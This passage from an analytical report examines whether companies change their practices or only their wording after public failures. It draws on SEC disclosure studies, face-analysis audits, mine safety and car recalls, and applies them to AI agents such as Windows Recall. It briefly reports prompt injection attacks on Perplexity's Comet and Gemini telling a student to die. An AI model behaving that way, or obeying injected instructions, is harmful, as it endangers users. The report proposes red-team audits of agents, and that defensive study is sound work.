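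**A second failure should reduce trust more than the first.** The evidence for this is limited. The Michigan experiment found that trust did not fully recover after repeated failures, but it did not show that each failure did more damage than the last. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a later betrayal might hurt more, but they did not test this. The Windows evidence is mixed. The 2024 outcry was over a product that could expose everything on a person's screen, while a slogan was enough to cause one in November 2025, so people may have become quicker to distrust Microsoft. But when Hagenah found a second security problem in Recall in 2026, it led to no delay or redesign, perhaps because fewer people had a reason to care once Recall was opt-in. These three events also differ in kind, whereas the experiments had a robot fail repeatedly at the same task.

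**More visible control should make people share more, whether or not the risk falls as much.** Microsoft's consent screen for agents, introduced in December 2025, is a good test of this. The experiments predict that people will give agents more access when Windows asks them first, and that those who choose "ask every time" will soon approve requests without reading them or switch to "always allow". Microsoft could check this by comparing how often people refuse the first request and the twentieth, but it has not published such figures. If most people settle on "always allow" within a few days, the consent screen will have made them more comfortable with agents while doing little to limit what agents can access.

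## Studies of many companies after public failures

Experiments on trust repair show how people react to a promise, but not whether companies keep their promises. To find that out, researchers compare many firms before and after public failures. Some of these studies found improvements in safety, while others found mostly new wording.

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term "decoupling" for the second outcome, in which an organisation adopts a policy for show while its work goes on as before. A software company might publish a rule that agents get only the access they need, while its developers keep releasing agents that can open every folder. This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt such policies because outsiders expect them, and that following the policies strictly would often get in the way of the work. They also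 argued that such organisations try to avoid inspection because an inspector would notice the gap between policy and practice.

Researchers need records of both what a company said and what it did to detect decoupling, but most studies have only one of the two.

### What companies tell investors about AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what companies say after AI failures. It uses the reports that companies with US-traded shares must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These filings must describe the company's material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They carry more weight than a blog post because, as *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains, false or incomplete statements can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. The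 SEC took 583 enforcement actions in the 2024 fiscal year.

Allmendinger and colleagues first collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. One database, run by the OECD, groups news reports about AI and includes cases where harm was only possible. For example, the OECD classes Hagenah's 2026 demonstration as an incident in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul*, although the entry identifies no victim. The researchers therefore screened the OECD's entries for actual harm.

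They then gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved in the incidents. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings about AI into the same 24 types of risk, such as security vulnerabilities or discrimination. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

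Finally, they checked whether the company had warned of the relevant type of risk before each incident, and whether it afterward warned of that risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately. They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
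| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet warned investors about that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

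The 5.2 percent figure slightly understates how often companies added a warning, because many incidents were of a type they had already disclosed. In the 1,049 cases without a prior warning, companies added one 9 percent of the time, which is still very low.

Companies that already had a warning rarely added to it after an incident. After 45 percent of the 845 incidents in the table's first row, the relevant passage stayed the same, and after another 44 percent the company changed the text without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 incidents, about 1 percent of all 1,901, led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved. Tesla made one of these revisions in July 2022, when it responded to a fatal crash by mentioning its Full Self-Driving feature by name. Meta's annual report of January 2026 is more typical. In it, Meta described "prompt injection, errors, and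 other issues related to AI agents" as things that might happen, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that the company did not acknowledge that the risk had already become real.

#### More warnings, but not because of a company's own failures

Warnings have become much more common. In 2022, 68 percent of incidents involved a type of risk that companies never disclosed, compared with 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But companies began warning about many types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, rather than each after its own incident, so they seem to have been responding to general attention to AI.

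Investors may not learn much from the added warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier cybersecurity research in which companies that warned of security risks were more likely to suffer a breach later. This link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies then included the warnings whether or not they were especially exposed.

Disclosure also depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The share for privacy incidents was in between, at less than half. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. The researchers could not test this directly because they did not observe what each incident cost.

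Their main result depends partly on how finely they divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share falls from 50 to 42 percent. It is still 26 percent if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. The sample also leaves out companies that were not publicly traded at the time, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

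#### Later filings and share prices

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether an investor could find a particular incident in a company's later filings. They searched the filings that 21 companies made in the 12 months after each of 307 incidents. The companies identified the incident itself in four cases (1.3 percent) and a related legal consequence in three more. In 278 cases, the filings contained only general language about that kind of technology or harm, and the language matched both the technology and the harm in fewer than a third of those cases. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their search had missed.

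The incidents that companies mentioned usually involved money or legal action. Examples include effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. More severe incidents were not clearly more likely to be mentioned, but with only seven disclosures, the study was unlikely to detect a difference. Its result of 1.3 percent is close to the 1 percent that Allmendinger and colleagues found for specific revisions. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because both studies drew on the AI Incident Database and on many of the same large companies.

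Investors sometimes punish AI failures. Across 120 failures at listed companies, share prices fell, with larger declines at small firms. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. If that ranking holds for agents, investors will react more to an assistant that gets things wrong than to one that collects too much data. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term fall of 21 percent beyond what market movements would explain. They studied only five firms, so the figure is a poor guide to a company of Microsoft's size.

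Allmendinger and colleagues also cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may simply have taken the risk into account beforehand. The smaller reaction also gives companies a reason to add a warning even if they do nothing to reduce the risk.

#### Why unchanged filings don't prove unchanged engineering

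The filings show what companies told investors, which may have little to do with what their engineers did. A warning about security flaws in AI remains true after a company fixes one flaw, because its other products may have more. Microsoft could have encrypted Recall's whole database without needing to change such a warning. An incident may also be too small to matter to investors in a very large company, even if it mattered a lot to users. Allmendinger and colleagues treat the missing disclosures as an absence of information, not as violations of the law.

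Some companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied clearly changed their products. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The researchers attribute these changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to the filings.

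Incident databases give little evidence of how companies respond to public failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in one database and found that only 48 had reports tagged as responses from the companies or others involved. The companies may have done nothing about the other 914, or they may have fixed the problem without any journalist writing about it. Researchers have to measure the product or the harm to find out whether companies changed their conduct.

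### Companies that improved

#### A public audit of face analysis

The clearest example in AI began in 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

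*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap between each product's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
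| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. These made fewer mistakes, with the largest improvement for darker-skinned women. The companies had no access to the test photographs, so they could not simply have trained their products to recognise them.

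The comparison group makes it more likely that the audit caused the improvement, but doesn't prove that it did. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also released a new version after being named in the 2019 results, which strengthens the case somewhat.

Without the second test, which was done by outsiders, the public would have had only IBM's own, lower error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its copy of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers in which the software was at least 99 percent confident.

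*Saving Face* also makes the main criticism of the audit, that such public tests may lead companies to fix only what they measure. It found that Amazon's and Microsoft's software performed most equally across groups when guessing gender, the task on which researchers had publicly tested it, and less equally on other tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that, in software that checks whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

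Fixing the measured fault can also cause a different harm. To make its software more accurate on more kinds of faces, IBM built a collection of photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to take part in face recognition research. An agent maker might similarly reduce errors but intrude further on users' privacy by giving the agent access to more personal files.

#### Mine safety records in financial reports

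The mine study comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity, because the information was public all along. US mine operators already had to report injuries and safety violations to a government agency, which published them on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies registered with the SEC to repeat this information in their financial reports and to file a separate notice each time an inspector found an imminent danger.

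Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study by Christensen, Floyd and colleagues comparing mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. After the rule took effect, safety citations at the first group fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the second. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* adds that the study covered 151 SEC-registered mine owners and measured citations per hour of inspection. Fewer inspections alone therefore can't explain the fall in citations. The owners could have become slower to report injuries, but that would not explain why inspectors also found fewer violations.

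Investors appear to be the reason safety improved. Mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much when a company filed a notice of imminent danger as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Share prices also reacted more negatively, with a median difference of 1.4 percentage points. The safety improvements reduced output per worker by about 0.9 percent compared with the other mines, which would not have happened if companies had only changed their wording.

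Different reporting rules may explain why this result seems to conflict with the AI filings, which rarely led to anything visible. Mine owners had to give exact counts and report every dangerous event of a certain kind, whether or not they thought investors would care. AI companies can decide that an incident is too small to mention and keep only a general warning.

#### Car recalls

Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, asked whether carmakers learn from recalls or only repair the cars they recall. They followed 27 carmakers in the US market from 1995 to 2011, for a total of 459 yearly observations. For each carmaker, they related the size of its recalls in one year to the number of defects in its cars the next year, and to injuries and further recalls the year after that.

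Larger car recalls led to fewer injuries and recalls later. Part of this effect came from carmakers improving the reliability of cars beyond those they had recalled. Kalaignanam and colleagues argue that managers have to look for the cause of a large recall but can dismiss a small one as an accident.

The improvement was larger at companies whose models shared more parts and factories, presumably because one fix could apply to many cars. It was smaller for brands that buyers already rated highly. A good reputation may protect a company from pressure to improve, though one might expect a company with more to lose to improve more.

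Some of the gain might have happened even if the company had learned nothing, because a year with unusually large recalls would tend to be followed by a better one. The link with reliability makes this less likely to explain all of the gain, but reliability can return to its normal level in the same way.

*The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that news coverage influenced managers' decisions to recall products voluntarily only when the defects were severe. If software companies behave similarly, press coverage will affect their response to an exposed database more than their response to a badly placed button, although Microsoft did eventually remove some of those buttons.

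### Companies that changed the appearance

Boycotts resemble the anger at Microsoft more closely than recalls do, because the critics often object to what a company stands for rather than to a single defect. In *Keeping Up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied how US companies reacted to activists' calls for consumer boycotts. The companies publicized their good works and social values more, especially when the boycott received a lot of press coverage. Such announcements could dilute the bad news without meeting the activists' demands.

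McDonnell and King measured publicity, so their study can't show that the companies left their practices unchanged. A company could have announced a charitable programme and also changed the practice that caused the boycott. The study does show that people should expect a burst of good news after a boycott whether or not anything else has changed, so that news is weak evidence of change.

Hospitals provide better evidence of decoupling because researchers could compare their security measures with their breaches. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They distinguished hospitals that had made security part of their routines from those that had adopted it mainly in name. Security technology was less effective at preventing breaches in the second group. Buying more of it did not by itself reduce breaches,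 and hospitals that integrated it into their work benefited only after some time.

The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from a statistical model using characteristics such as size, age and ownership, without observing staff at work. Smaller hospitals may have had more breaches for reasons unrelated to symbolic adoption, such as a shortage of trained staff. Even so, the study is a warning against treating a list of security features as proof of security. For example, a company that buys software to monitor its AI agents gains little if nobody reads the alerts.

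#### What makers of AI agents publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what companies had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. For each agent they looked for eight kinds of information about safety, testing and social impact. Of the resulting 240 entries, 135 were blank.

- 15 of the 30 agents came under a published safety framework, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.
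- Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.
- 25 had no published results from the company's own safety tests.
- 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.
- Nine had published scores showing how capable they were.

From outside, decoupling would look like the gap between the first item and the third. Staufer and colleagues call this gap a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but are selective about sharing the evidence needed to judge the risk. Testing the model alone doesn't provide that evidence, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

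A safeguard may exist even where an entry is blank, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies replied with substantive comments. Some companies may run good tests and keep the results private for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers.

The Index also offers a rough check on whether public failures make companies more open. The eight agents with known incidents or reported security problems include Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight categories, and Manus, which had information in just one. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, falls between them. After security researchers found several ways to attack Comet with prompt injection in 2025, Perplexity published research on reducing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety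 tests of Comet itself and no outside testing. So a public failure doesn't reliably lead a company to publish evidence. However, the Index describes a single moment, so it can't show what each company published before its failure.

### Why some companies improved

In the three cases of improvement, outsiders could measure the fault, whether it was errors in a face analysis product, injuries in a mine or defects in a car. Rewriting a policy doesn't change these numbers. Boycotted companies usually faced a broader moral complaint, which a company can claim to have answered without anyone being able to prove otherwise.

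Somebody independent also measured the fault again. Raji and Buolamwini repeated their test, government inspectors returned to the mines, and a defective car could cause another recall. Meyer and Rowan thought decoupled organisations would avoid this kind of repeated inspection. At hospitals, by contrast, outsiders could count breaches but could not easily see whether staff followed the security routines. Breaches are also rare at any one hospital, so a careless hospital could go years without being found out.

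Measurement alone was not enough. The mines' records had been public for years, and safety improved further once investors noticed them and could sell their shares. The companies in the face analysis audit risked losing business customers, who could compare three named products and choose another. Carmakers had to pay for recalls and risked losing buyers. Hagenah's second test of Recall found a specific fault that others could check, but Microsoft faced few consequences and left the fault in place.

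Companies may also be more likely to disclose harms that could cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies often did not disclose fraud, even though it is a serious harm. They note that US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, and argue that fines from public authorities could make such harms matter to investors. The mine study supports that argument, but only for harms that are counted.

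These patterns come from a handful of studies in different industries, and part of the contrast comes from how researchers work. They measure whether a fault improves when they can, but otherwise tend to study press releases and filings, which can reveal only changes in wording. Some of the boycotted companies may have improved in ways no one recorded. The hospital study is the main exception, because it measured an outcome and still found that formal adoption was not enough.

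### How far cars, mines and hospitals resemble software agents

An agent's mistakes are easier to overlook than a mining injury or a car crash, so a count of reported harms would miss much of what goes wrong. The count could even fall as attackers get better at hiding. Success rates in controlled attacks are a better equivalent of the mine statistics, because the tester knows what the agent should have done.

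The mine and car studies also depended on public agencies that collect data from every company. No agency collects comparable data on AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so customers and investors can't react to the reports.

Another difference is that people who write prompt injections keep adapting to new defences, while a corrected brake design stays corrected. Hospitals also face attackers who adapt, so they are the closest of the three comparisons on security. They are less similar as businesses, because they use software written by others, while Microsoft can redesign its own.

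Software companies can fix a fault faster than carmakers, which have to bring vehicles back to a garage. Microsoft, for example, can send a correction to every PC within days. The lesson about shared parts probably applies to software too, since a better container for agents in Windows would protect users of every agent that runs in it. But many agents combine one company's model with another company's tools. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their Index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the company that sells an agent may be unable to fix the part that failed.

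Face analysis is the nearest comparison to agents because it was software, outsiders could test it without the makers' help, and Microsoft was one of the companies that improved. Researchers could test agents similarly by running the same undisclosed attacks against several named products, publishing the results together and repeating the test after each major update. This would be harder than Raji and Buolamwini's work, because a photograph has one correct label, while an agent with access to a user's email and files can fail in many ways. Companies might also defend against only the attacks in the test, so researchers would have to keep changing the attacks.
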